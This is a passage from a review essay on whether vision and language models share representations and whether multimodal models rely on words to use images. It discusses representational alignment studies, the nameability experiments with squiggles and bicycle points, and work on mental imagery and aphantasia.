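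Zhang and colleagues' own synthetic test suggests an explanation. They generated pairs of artificial spaces with the same underlying arrangement, but scattered the points up to five times as widely in one of them. The gap favoured the less scattered space and grew with the scatter, although no learning had taken place and neither space had moved towards the other. The gap depends on how close related items are to one another compared with the distances between clusters. Shrinking a whole space would have no effect, because every item would keep its neighbours. Captions may cluster tightly because they leave out so much detail. "A dog runs on a beach" fits thousands of different photographs. In the point-cloud tests, each text was only a category name and a brief description of the shape.

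The gap also didn't grow with model size, so this result doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis that models converge as they become more powerful. They treat the constant gap as a sign that the effect is robust, and leave tracking it during training to future work.

They also found that language models resemble one another more than image models do, with an average CKA of 0.904 against 0.857, and suggest that language models are closer to convergence. A simpler explanation is that all 29 language models were trained to predict the next token, whereas the image models were trained in several different ways.

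Zhang and colleagues use the information bottleneck to explain why language would attract other representations. This is the idea that a good representation keeps as little of its input as possible while still predicting what matters. They argue that strong compression favours discrete parts that combine, as words do, but they present this as an interpretation, not a proof. Tight clusters aren't evidence of parts that combine, since Gärdenfors's regions around prototypes could also form them.

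### Larger collections and better captions

A collection of 1,024 items may also be too small to show much. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items. In a small collection, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbour of a car photo in an image model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model can be a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

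For DINOv2 and a language model, agreement at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in the largest, which means they shared an average of 1.35 and 0.08 of their ten neighbours, respectively. Most of the matches the team looked at in the largest collection were near-duplicate pictures that they had failed to remove. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

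Agreement between image and language models did hold steady when k stayed at one hundredth of the collection's size. Huh's test used a similar fraction, ten neighbours out of 1,024, so it had measured agreement about broad groupings. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model form similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

For ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words, longer captions stopped improving agreement at 100 to 250 words. On CKA, which depends mostly on broad differences, agreement reached 83 to 92% of the level between two image models. On a comparison of the rank order of all the distances, it reached only 51 to 58%. Within single categories, where the differences are finest, the rank-order figure was 77 to 85%, so the models don't always agree less on finer differences.

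Koepke and colleagues also found that language models' agreement with vision models had stopped rising as the language models improved at reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions hide part of the trend. Using careful human descriptions, they found a correlation of 0.66 between language models' scores on a broad knowledge test and their agreement with DINOv3, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematical problems was not significantly correlated with agreement, which makes sense if the vision and language models share knowledge of everyday things.

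The best pairs of an image model and a text model scored just above 0.3 in this study, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These image-text pairs agreed more closely than CLIP's image and text networks, which were trained together. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they have defended the trend only for broad groupings.

### Can one linear map translate between the spaces?

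Two spaces could have different coordinates and still contain the same relations. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear map can carry every concept's vector in one space to its counterpart in the other if and only if every linear relation in the first space also holds in the second. For instance, if zebra = horse + stripes among the image vectors, the same equation must hold among the word vectors. If all the similarities between concepts also match, the map can preserve every length and angle, as a rotation does.

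They then argue that real models meet neither condition. Two photographs of city streets had a similarity of 0.96, while their captions had a similarity of 0.44. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs had a similarity of −0.06. Across a large set of captioned photographs, the typical mismatch between an image model and a text model was about three times as large as the mismatch between models of the same kind.

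For the other condition, Gideoni and colleagues used 15,455 analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", and represented each concept visually by averaging the vectors of several photographs. Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Because the differences come from what pictures and words contain, they expect them to persist in larger models. For example, the word "green" in a caption doesn't specify the shade, so no map from text representations to image representations can recover it.

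The analogy test favours text, because its analogies come from a collection made for words and include facts that a photograph cannot show, such as Paris being a capital. Analogies about shapes or textures might give the opposite result. The theorem also concerns exact relations, and 746 concept vectors in a space of 768 dimensions will normally have none, so some linear map will fit every concept perfectly by memorising it. The better test is whether a map works for concepts that were not used to fit it. Gideoni and colleagues ran such a test on combined vision-language models, which mostly failed to name the kinds of object left out of their paired training. They accept that weaker versions of the Platonic hypothesis, which claim only partial agreement, are probably true.

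### Vectors defined by their effects

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also test a map on words that were not used to fit it, but they compare a different kind of vector. Suppose a network scores the word "dog" by taking the dot product of its final state with a vector u. Adding a small vector δ at an earlier layer changes the final state by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the final state responds to such changes, averaged over many inputs. The score therefore changes by roughly u·Jδ = (Jᵀu)·δ. For a δ of a given size, the score rises most when δ points in the direction of v = Jᵀu. Every word in a language model has such a vector v, and so does every category in an image classifier.

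Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two networks using some words, then used it to transfer vectors for other words from one network to the other. They tried this with 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without seeing any text. In all 437 pairings, and in both directions, the transferred vectors on average pushed the receiving network towards the right word or category. Vectors from language models multiplied the odds of the right category by about 20.

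The agreement is only partial. On a logarithmic scale, the transferred vectors had 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving network's own vectors. The scores of closely related categories also rose about two-thirds as much as the target category's score, so the transferred information was largely broad rather than specific to the target. This fits Koepke and colleagues' results.

These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues because the two papers measured different things. Gideoni and colleagues examined where photographs and captions lie relative to one another, while Murphy and Brostow examined which pushes change an answer. Pose and lighting affect where a photograph of a dog lands, but may hardly affect whether the network answers "dog". Murphy and Brostow could compare both kinds of vector in Qwen3-VL. The average activations for words showed no detectable similarity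 to a language model's, with a correlation of 0.07, below what shuffled data can produce. The correlation for the effect vectors was 0.33. Both papers find limited agreement, so their results are closer than their headlines ("linearly unalignable" and "agree approximately up to a rotation") suggest.

Although the classifiers had seen no text, language influenced their training. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so people had used words to decide which photographs belonged together. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without such labels. Their activations align with those of language models, but their effect vectors did not, even after Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier. The effect vectors of a self-supervised video encoder did align with those of other video models when Murphy and Brostow traced effects through a larger classifier, trained on 174 labelled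 actions. Effect vectors may therefore align because the models' outputs were trained on categories that people have named.

### Does the shared structure come from scenes or from wording?

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer some evidence that the shared structure comes from the scenes themselves. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give related inputs similar vectors, while another rule keeps the vectors from all becoming the same. Suppose one encoder trains on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of captions, and both sets of pairs link the same scenes equally often. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealised conditions, the two encoders learn the same vectors up to a rotation.

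One condition of the proof is that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) describes a case where this fails. If both members of every pair show the same state of the world, training never relates one state to another, and countless arrangements are equally good. The proof therefore also needs pairs that link different but related scenes. It also assumes that each input fully determines its scene, which no caption does.

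The experiments don't depend on the proof. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder of 109 million parameters on pairs of texts about the same scene, so that it would learn to ignore the choice of words. On Huh's test it scored 0.184 with DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. A text encoder can evidently match vision models more closely when its training discourages it from tracking wording, which counts against the idea that vision models are converging on features peculiar to language. The encoder may still use grammar to determine who is chasing whom, but it would then share with DINOv2 a representation of the scene rather than of the sentence. Like most of the other studies, this one tested only broad groupings.

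### What the competing views can take from this

None of these measures can detect grammar. Each represents a photograph, caption or word as a single vector and compares the vectors, so two models could match perfectly whether or not their vectors have parts with roles. Defenders of the language of thought can cite similarities between the models' categories as some support for abstract content, but not for predicates, logical operators or truth. That support is weaker where people had already sorted the photographs by labelling them.

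Goodman thought that resemblance depends on labels, so he would have expected labels to matter. The effect vectors of ImageNet classifiers fit this view well. DINOv2 is harder to explain on his view, because it was trained without labels and its broad groupings still match those of language models.

The evidence supports the geometric view most, because the models agree on similarities between items, and rotating a space preserves those similarities. But it doesn't favour a single conceptual space for all models, because the distances between images differ in fine detail from the distances between their captions. Gärdenfors could explain the broad agreement by saying that communication brings people's conceptual spaces together, since people took most of the photographs and wrote the text that these models learned from.

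Most of these tests are of limited use for assessing the picture-like view, because they reduce a photograph to one vector and so can't test Fodor's parts principle. Koepke and colleagues found fine-grained structure that image models share with one another but not with language models. This structure could come from picture-like encoding or from any other format that keeps details captions omit.

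These results are all compatible with Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's view, because models with matching distances may still differ in format. A table of road distances and a map can give the same distances between towns, but it is much easier to plan a detour with the map.

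## Do models that take in images depend on words to use them?

A vision-language model could answer a question about a photograph by comparing visual details directly, or by putting what the photograph shows into words and reasoning with those. If the model depends on words, it should do worse on things that have no established name, even when its vectors contain the details it needs.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *VLMs Need Words* by asking models to find the same item in two images. Only some of the items had names.

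### Matching points on two bicycles

In a typical question, a label in the first photograph marks a point on a bicycle, and four labels in the second mark points on another bicycle. The model has to say which of the four is on the same part, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The photographs cover 18 kinds of object. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the points by nameability, meaning whether an established word exists for them, as it does for a pedal but not for the place where the handlebars meet the stem. This gave them 11,362 questions about named points and 11,792 about unnamed ones.

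They obtained answers in three ways. For a direct answer, the model had to give a letter immediately. For written reasoning, it could reason in text first. The third method, a probe, used the model's internal vectors instead of its answer. At each layer of the language model, the probe took the vectors for a small square around each point and chose the option whose vectors were most similar to those of the reference point.

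The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. The table includes two more tasks, with shapes and faces.

| Items to match | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Probe | Probe's lead over the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
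| Invented shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Famous faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

Unnamed points are somewhat harder to match even for the probe, whose accuracy falls by 7 percentage points. But the accuracy of written reasoning falls by more than 17 percentage points, so the extra difficulty explains only part of that larger drop.

The models' written reasoning suggests how names help. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B wrote that the reference point was on an aircraft's nose cone, described one option the same way, and chose it. In another, it described two points on a car as the "top of the rear window", although one was at the bottom, and chose the wrong option.

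The probe has some unfair advantages over the model. The experimenters give it the points' exact locations, whereas the model has to find the labels in the picture, and the probe's score comes from whichever layer did best. These advantages apply to both named and unnamed points, so they inflate both gaps but don't obviously explain why one is larger. Two weak models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, showed the opposite pattern, with a larger gap on named points. Their direct answers were barely better than guessing, so they may have been too poor at the task to benefit from names.

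### Shapes, faces and paintings

For the shape task, Shahgir and colleagues used ten familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, and a set of squiggles that a program made by drawing smooth curves through random points. Written reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. It raised the 2B version's score on familiar shapes from 54.1% to 97.3%, but left its score on squiggles near chance. In one answer, the 2B model described the reference squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and then described the wrong option as having one too.

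Squiggles also look more like one another than a star looks like a circle, so these sets differ in more than nameability.

The face task used generated portraits of celebrities and of people who don't exist, all of them East Asian men so that the models could not rely on sex or ethnicity. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two gaps were almost equal, at 7.6 and 8.4 points. The probe's accuracy dropped by almost 19 points on unknown faces, so most of the difficulty with them was already present in the vectors. The result for the 2B version fit the hypothesis better, with gaps of 20.1 and 29.7 points.

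In the last task, the models had to find a painting in the same style as another, which in practice meant one by the same painter. With written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it couldn't. The probe's score also fell, from 68.2% to 51.2%. Painters whom a model recognises may have more distinctive styles.

### Finding words with the logit lens

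A language model's final step turns its last vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to vectors from earlier layers. For a vector h, it computes

p = softmax(U · LayerNorm(h))

where the matrix U has one row per vocabulary entry and LayerNorm is layer normalisation. The entry with the highest probability is the word the model would produce if processing stopped there.

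Shahgir and colleagues applied the lens to image tokens in Gemma-3-12B. For a patch on a star, the lens gave irrelevant words such as "and" up to about layer 30. For the next few layers it gave words like "triangle" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34, and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. For a patch on a squiggle, it gave "legs".

To compare many shapes, the team collected the top word for each of a shape's image tokens and measured how much the sets of words for two shapes differed. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the distinct words that appear in only one of the two sets. Suppose the lens gives "star", "pointed" and "red" for one shape and "circle", "round" and "red" for another. Four of the five distinct words appear in only one set, so the distance is 0.8. If two squiggles give "legs", "line" and "red" and "legs", "curve" and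 "red", two of the four do, so the distance is 0.5. In both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, familiar shapes and faces had larger distances than unfamiliar ones from layer 4 onwards.

This shows that words are available to distinguish familiar items, but not that the model uses them. To test whether it does, the experimenters had to change which items had names.

### Teaching names and teaching the task

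The team first trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B to name squiggles. Each training example paired a single image with a question such as "What is this shape called?", and none required matching shapes across two images. The three groups of names were words for ordinary objects (such as "brick"), human names (such as "John") and random strings (such as "0QK2Z2").

In a separate experiment, the team trained the original models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of images. The table shows the percentage of squiggles that the models then matched correctly when they answered directly.

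| Extra training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings as names | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Names of ordinary objects | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| Matching task, tested on new squiggles | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Every set of names helped, and Qwen3-VL-2B's reasoning became very simple, such as that the reference was a brick and option D was a brick, so the answer was D. Because the shapes stayed the same, their complexity can't explain the improvement. But naming practice also improved the probe's scores, so the models may have learned to distinguish the squiggles better as well as learning their names. A control group that practised on the same squiggles without names would help separate these effects. It's also unclear why Gemma did best with random strings and Qwen with ordinary words.

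Models trained on the task did better than models taught names for the squiggles, even though only the second group was tested on squiggles it had already learned. The skill also transferred to mazes with a 5 by 5 grid, where Qwen3-VL-2B reached 90.5% and Gemma-3-4B 99.3%, although performance fell on larger mazes. Under the logit lens, the words for the squiggles were less distinctive in the task-trained Qwen model than in the one that had learned ordinary names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the task-trained models had learned to compare visual details directly, since they had no names for the new shapes.

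Dependence on words can therefore be learned in training, and a model doesn't need a name for a shape to represent it well enough to recognise it again. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this dependence to the usual training on captions and instructions, which they think rewards models for using words as a shortcut. That is plausible, but they did not vary the original training to check.

The habit was also harder to change on real photographs. After squiggle training, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 52.3% on named points but only from 32.4% to 38.1% on unnamed ones, so the gap grew. This could be because the new skill still works better where names are available, or because named parts such as pedals are easier to tell apart by sight.

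The experiments count against the theory that a model can use a picture only by translating it into a spoken language such as English. They don't refute Fodor's language of thought, whose symbols need not correspond to any spoken word. A defender of Fodor could point out that "the same shape as", applied to squiggles and then to mazes, is an abstract relation of the kind such a language should express. The defender would then need evidence that the network has a separable state for that relation, like the evidence the DISCOVER edits provided for grammatical roles in text.

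### Does a nearby word make an image token verbal?

Well before these experiments, in 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found single units in CLIP that responded to both a thing and its written name. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". The team also got CLIP to classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Both findings show that written words affect how CLIP classifies a picture. They don't show that CLIP has to convert a photograph of a spider into the word before the unit responds. CLIP processes a written word as a picture too, and a unit can respond to two kinds of picture without translating one into the other.

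Krojer and colleagues compared the image tokens inside language models with words in context, and found that an average of 68% of the tokens were interpretable. In their method, LatentLens, they ran almost three million captions through each language model and stored the vectors for the words at eight layers. They then looked for the stored vectors closest to each image token. For a patch on a clock tower, for example, the closest might be the vector for "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged which tokens were interpretable, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

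With the logit lens, only 24% of the tokens were interpretable, partly because it looks for the word that should come next. For an image containing the written word "couch", it gave "potato", while LatentLens gave "couch". The share of tokens interpretable with LatentLens ranges from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to about a third for two models with over 30 billion parameters.

These figures don't establish that the tokens' content is verbal. LatentLens can return only words, because its collection contains nothing else, and some word will always be closest. A token near "clocks" may also contain information that the word leaves out, such as the angle of the hands or the shade of the stone. For example, the logit lens returned only a misleading word for one of the squiggles, yet the probe could match squiggles 86.1% of the time from the same kind of vector. An image token may also resemble a word vector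 from the middle of a language model because the word vector has become more like a representation of the scene.

Image tokens from DINOv2, which learned without captions, were also consistently interpretable, which weakens the case that models depend on words to use images. But language could still have shaped these tokens through the connector, which was trained on captions. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words LatentLens finds affect a model's answers.

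### Errors in the encoder and in the language model

When a model misses a visual detail, the detail may be missing from the encoder's output, or the language model may fail to use it. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at several stages to find where the failure occurs. For dog breeds in LLaVA-NEXT, an open vision-language model, probe accuracy was 90.4% on the encoder's output, 87.2% on the connector's output and 37.5% on the language model's output vectors. The model's written answers were correct 31.0% of the time. Accuracy fell less for counting, from 94.4% at the encoder to 81.2% in the written answers.

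Dog breeds have names, so this failure has a different cause from the failure on squiggles. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune a LLaVA model concerned dog breeds, and they suspect the model never learned to connect the visual details with the names. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled photographs of the breeds in the test.

The pattern was reversed for spatial relations such as "left of". Probes on the encoder's output did poorly, and the model's answers were better than theirs. Chandhok and colleagues take this as a sign of a weak encoder. But their probes used the average of all the patch vectors, which discards the patches' arrangement in the grid, so the probes may have missed information about layout that the language model could still use.

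Dividing these systems into a visual encoder and a verbal language model is too simple, because the language model can evidently process visual information too. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied how models recognise parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They blocked attention between the patches showing the part and the rest of the picture, then used the logit lens to measure how highly the right word still ranked. Blocking attention only in the language model made little difference. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model largely recovered the missing information by combining patches itself. Blocking it in both networks made most parts hard to identify. An error that arises in the language model therefore need not be a verbal one.

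Names seem to matter for recalling facts. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models about celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals in photographs. When a model gave a wrong answer about something it could recognise, they asked again with the name in the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" In 13 to 21% of all cases, depending on the model and the collection, adding the name turned a wrong answer into a right one. In those cases, the model could recall the fact when given the name, but not from the picture alone. Errors that remained with the name were more common, at 37 to 64% of cases, so missing knowledge was the larger problem. The recognition check was a yes-or-no question that supplied the name, so a model could pass it without being able to produce the name unprompted.

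### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models of January 2026 on 388 visual puzzles that are hard to solve in words, such as following one line through a tangle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and a group of adults 94.1%. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers attributed the low scores to the models compressing shapes into words. This explanation is consistent with the squiggle results, but they did not test it by comparing named with unnamed shapes. They also gave image generators a version that required drawing the answer on the picture. The best generator solved 18.3% of these puzzles, and none solved any of the mazes. The scores of the two versions aren't comparable, but removing the need to answer in words was clearly not enough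 for the generators to solve most of the puzzles.

Newer models have improved on some related tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models interpret scientific images, and lets them inspect the images with code and other tools. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, answering 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three attempts. Because a model can measure an image with code, a correct answer doesn't show how well it can compare details using its vectors alone.

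The examples in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) are closer to everyday uses of sight. In one, the model must judge whether two more white books would fit on a shelf, and in another, whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough are taking its weight. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got both wrong on all three attempts. They answered that the plough's chains were slack, when they were taut. English has words for both conditions, so a missing word can't explain the mistake. A few published examples are weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

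Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests a non-verbal task, in which a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result, on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. The score measures how well the connections between rooms in the plan match the apartment's, and a model could work those out in sentences such as "the kitchen opens onto the hall" before drawing anything.

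None of these tests compares items that differ mainly in whether they have names, so they don't show whether the strongest models still depend on words. Outsiders could repeat the squiggle test on those models, with and without invented names, but a probe would require access to their internal vectors, which developers generally don't provide.

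## Can tasks thought to need mental pictures be done without them?

The squiggle experiments gave models pictures and tested whether they needed words. Psychologists have long asked the reverse about people, whether someone who hears a description needs a mental picture to work out what it describes. Language models offer a new way to study this because they can attempt such tasks from text alone.

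### Rotation times and an imaginary island

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of figures built from cubes and asked whether the two figures had the same shape or were mirror images. Decision times rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by roughly a second for every 60 degrees, as if people were turning a mental picture at a steady speed. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues later had people memorise a map of an imaginary island and shift their attention from one landmark to another, which took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn concluded that mental images are depictive, meaning that their parts stand for parts of the scene and the distances between those parts stand for distances in the scene.

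Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's ally in defending the language of thought, replied that descriptions could produce the same data. People know that longer journeys take more time, so when asked to imagine one, they may reproduce the timing they expect, even if no inner picture makes them do so. Pylyshyn called this knowledge tacit because people need not be able to state it. He reported that distance no longer affected the timing when people imagined a light going out at one place and another coming on elsewhere. His reply explains the island experiment better than the cube experiment, because Shepard and Metzler had asked people only to compare shapes, not to imagine turning them.

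By 2015 Kosslyn and Joel Pearson considered the debate settled in favour of pictures, but research on people without imagery has since reopened it. According to *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), 1 to 4% of people report no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. They do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks and tend to report using verbal strategies. Some researchers think they have unconscious images. Others think they can't picture how objects look but can still represent where things are.

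### Making an umbrella from a D and a J

In 1989 Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published a task that seemed to require a mental picture. Participants imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left, and attached a capital J to the bottom centre. The turn puts the D's straight side at the bottom and makes its curve a dome, so the result looks like an umbrella. The letters' names don't suggest an umbrella, so people apparently have to build the shape and then recognise it.

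Tasks that involve picturing letters should be hard for a system that has only read text. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, argued that language models learn how words occur together but miss their physical form, such as the shapes of letters. But text also describes letter shapes, and a model could combine "a D on its side is a dome" with "a J is a hook".

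McCarty and Morales reworded 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones. They tested 100 people, who each heard recordings of 15 items and weren't allowed to draw. Many items have several reasonable answers, so 376 other people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales averaged these ratings with their own to get the final score.

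| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

GPT-5 did significantly better than people, and so did Gemini 3 Pro, which McCarty and Morales added in a revision. They say the same of o3, but its p value of .0067 is above the threshold of .0028 they set to account for 18 comparisons.

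The only participant with the lowest possible imagery score on a standard questionnaire came fifth out of the 100. One person's result is weak evidence, but across the whole group, people with more vivid imagery did no better. The task therefore doesn't seem to depend on conscious mental pictures, at least in the way psychologists had assumed.

### Does a text task show a verbal process?

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success. The models may reason only with descriptions learned from text. They may use visual information from training on images, but hold it in a language-like form. Or they may form something like pictures.

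The first explanation has the least support. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both accept images, so their success can't show what a model can learn from text alone. The text-only Qwen 3 did worst, and none of the open models matched people. Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, scored higher than Qwen 3, but the difference wasn't significant.

McCarty and Morales doubt the third explanation because image generators are poor at combining parts and o3 did worse when it had to generate an image at each step. This is weak evidence about o3's internal states, since a separate image tool made the drawings, and a faulty drawing can cause errors whatever format the model uses internally.

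GPT-5's improvement with longer reasoning suggests that written steps help. But the improvement may also come from the extra computation each word gives the network, or from information that the vectors behind the words carry and the words leave out. Aligning images with text embeddings doesn't necessarily make a model represent visual information "textually (and therefore propositionally)", though McCarty and Morales suggest that it does. The same objection applied to the image tokens that lay close to words.

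Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether models use visual training when they receive only text. They averaged a model's vectors for text and for images separately, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length one to get a direction v. While the model worked on a text task, they removed this direction from each internal vector h, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. In Chameleon-7B, removing v at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about following a described route and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions.

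These figures need caution. The route questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost only its spatial information should still get about half of them right. Chameleon-7B fell from 42% to about 14%, so the removal probably also disrupted how it answered. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 82.2% to 6.5% on questions about arrangements of coloured objects. Its score on a logic task didn't fall, but that score was already close to guessing. Removing random directions lowered scores much less, and several models' scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed. These two results are better evidence that the effect is selective.

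Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a related text-only model, had almost no effect. But removing a direction taken from a vision-language version of Qwen selectively damaged a text-only Qwen model too, so models can learn some of the information in these directions from text alone. Zhang and colleagues leave open what format this information takes. Their results support the second explanation's claim that visual training affects reasoning about text, but not its claim that the visual information takes a language-like form.

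### When generated pictures help

If pictures suit some problems better than words, a model that can draw should benefit from drawing its intermediate steps. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BAGEL, an open model that produces both text and images, by training versions of it on worked solutions with or without pictures. The version that drew was better at predicting where the holes in a folded sheet would be after unfolding, and at working out an unseen side of a stack of cubes. On paper folding, it needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the version that described each state in words.

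The cube task suggests why. The verbal version had to write each view as a grid of characters and almost never got the shape right, while the drawn views were right more than half the time. Drawing gave no clear advantage in mazes, where the model only has to track a position. Probes could read that position from the network's internal vectors even when the written reasoning left it out, so a model can track a position without describing or drawing it.

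Without such training, drawing usually makes models' answers less accurate. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had models describe a helpful picture, obtain it from an image generator and then answer a question about the original image. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 points across 13 pairings of a model with a generator. In one case, the generator replaced the small blue stool in the question with a large white one. On the same 43 questions, accuracy was 72.1% with a crop of the original photograph and 51.2% with a generated close-up.

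Accuracy rose consistently only on questions about whether an object would fit in a given place, improving in 12 of the 13 pairings, by up to 23.8 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that a drawing helps here because it shows the hypothetical scene. But they also tested one pairing, which had gained 8.9 points on this task, with and without the picture while keeping the written plan the same. The picture added only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, so much of the gain may have come from writing the plan.

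In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that people find easier to solve by eye, such as moving cars at odd angles out of a crowded car park. Drawing, video generation and special "latent" tokens brought no reliable gain over text. Bad drawings were only part of the problem, because the models often failed to use even correct pictures of each step. Yet Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 matched people on the car park puzzle when the researchers gave the models every car's position and size as numbers, a format that people would find extremely cumbersome. A puzzle that people solve with pictures can evidently also be solved by calculation.

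Latent tokens are vectors that a model feeds back to itself without turning them into words or pixels. Several models seem to make little use of them, though they look like a promising medium for imagery. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the latent tokens of four models with zeros, noise or unrelated image content, or skipped them. For every model and test, at least one of these changes left accuracy almost the same. They then trained a model on a puzzle with rotated shapes, in which the tokens carried information the model needed. It got 86% right with correct tokens but only 33% with tokens it produced itself, compared with 25% for guessing. So a model can learn to use such tokens, but producing good ones is harder.

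Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, also found that altering latent tokens barely changed the answers. They rewrote one latent-token model's training pictures as verbal descriptions, and a model trained on the descriptions scored 4 to 5 points higher than the latent-token model on two tests. Ko, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Oddin*, got more encouraging results with a more recent system, which they trained to replace intermediate pictures with latent tokens. It outperformed systems that drew the pictures on average over seven visual tasks. The tokens attended to relevant parts of the image, but attention alone doesn't show that the answers depended on the tokens.

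Reasoning in words does not always help either. Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, found that prompting models to reason step by step in text consistently lowered their accuracy on spatial questions about images. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 on the letter puzzles, perhaps because the puzzles were given as text, already divided into simple parts.

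### Symbolic codes and human mistakes

These studies mostly measure how often a system is right. Comparing its mistakes with people's also helps show whether it works as they do. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on memory tasks, such as judging whether two objects seen at different moments belonged to the same category. Some networks received photographs that a pretrained image encoder had turned into vectors, while others received symbolic codes that listed each object's category, identity, position, rotation and size.

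The networks with codes were more accurate, scoring 93 to 99% on new examples, compared with 70 to 81% for those with photographs. But the networks with photographs were more like people in which trials they tended to get right. Bai and colleagues correlated each network's chance of answering a trial correctly with the share of people who got it right. The correlation was 0.199 higher on average for the networks with photographs, even when the researchers used earlier versions of the code-trained networks, whose accuracy was close to 80%.

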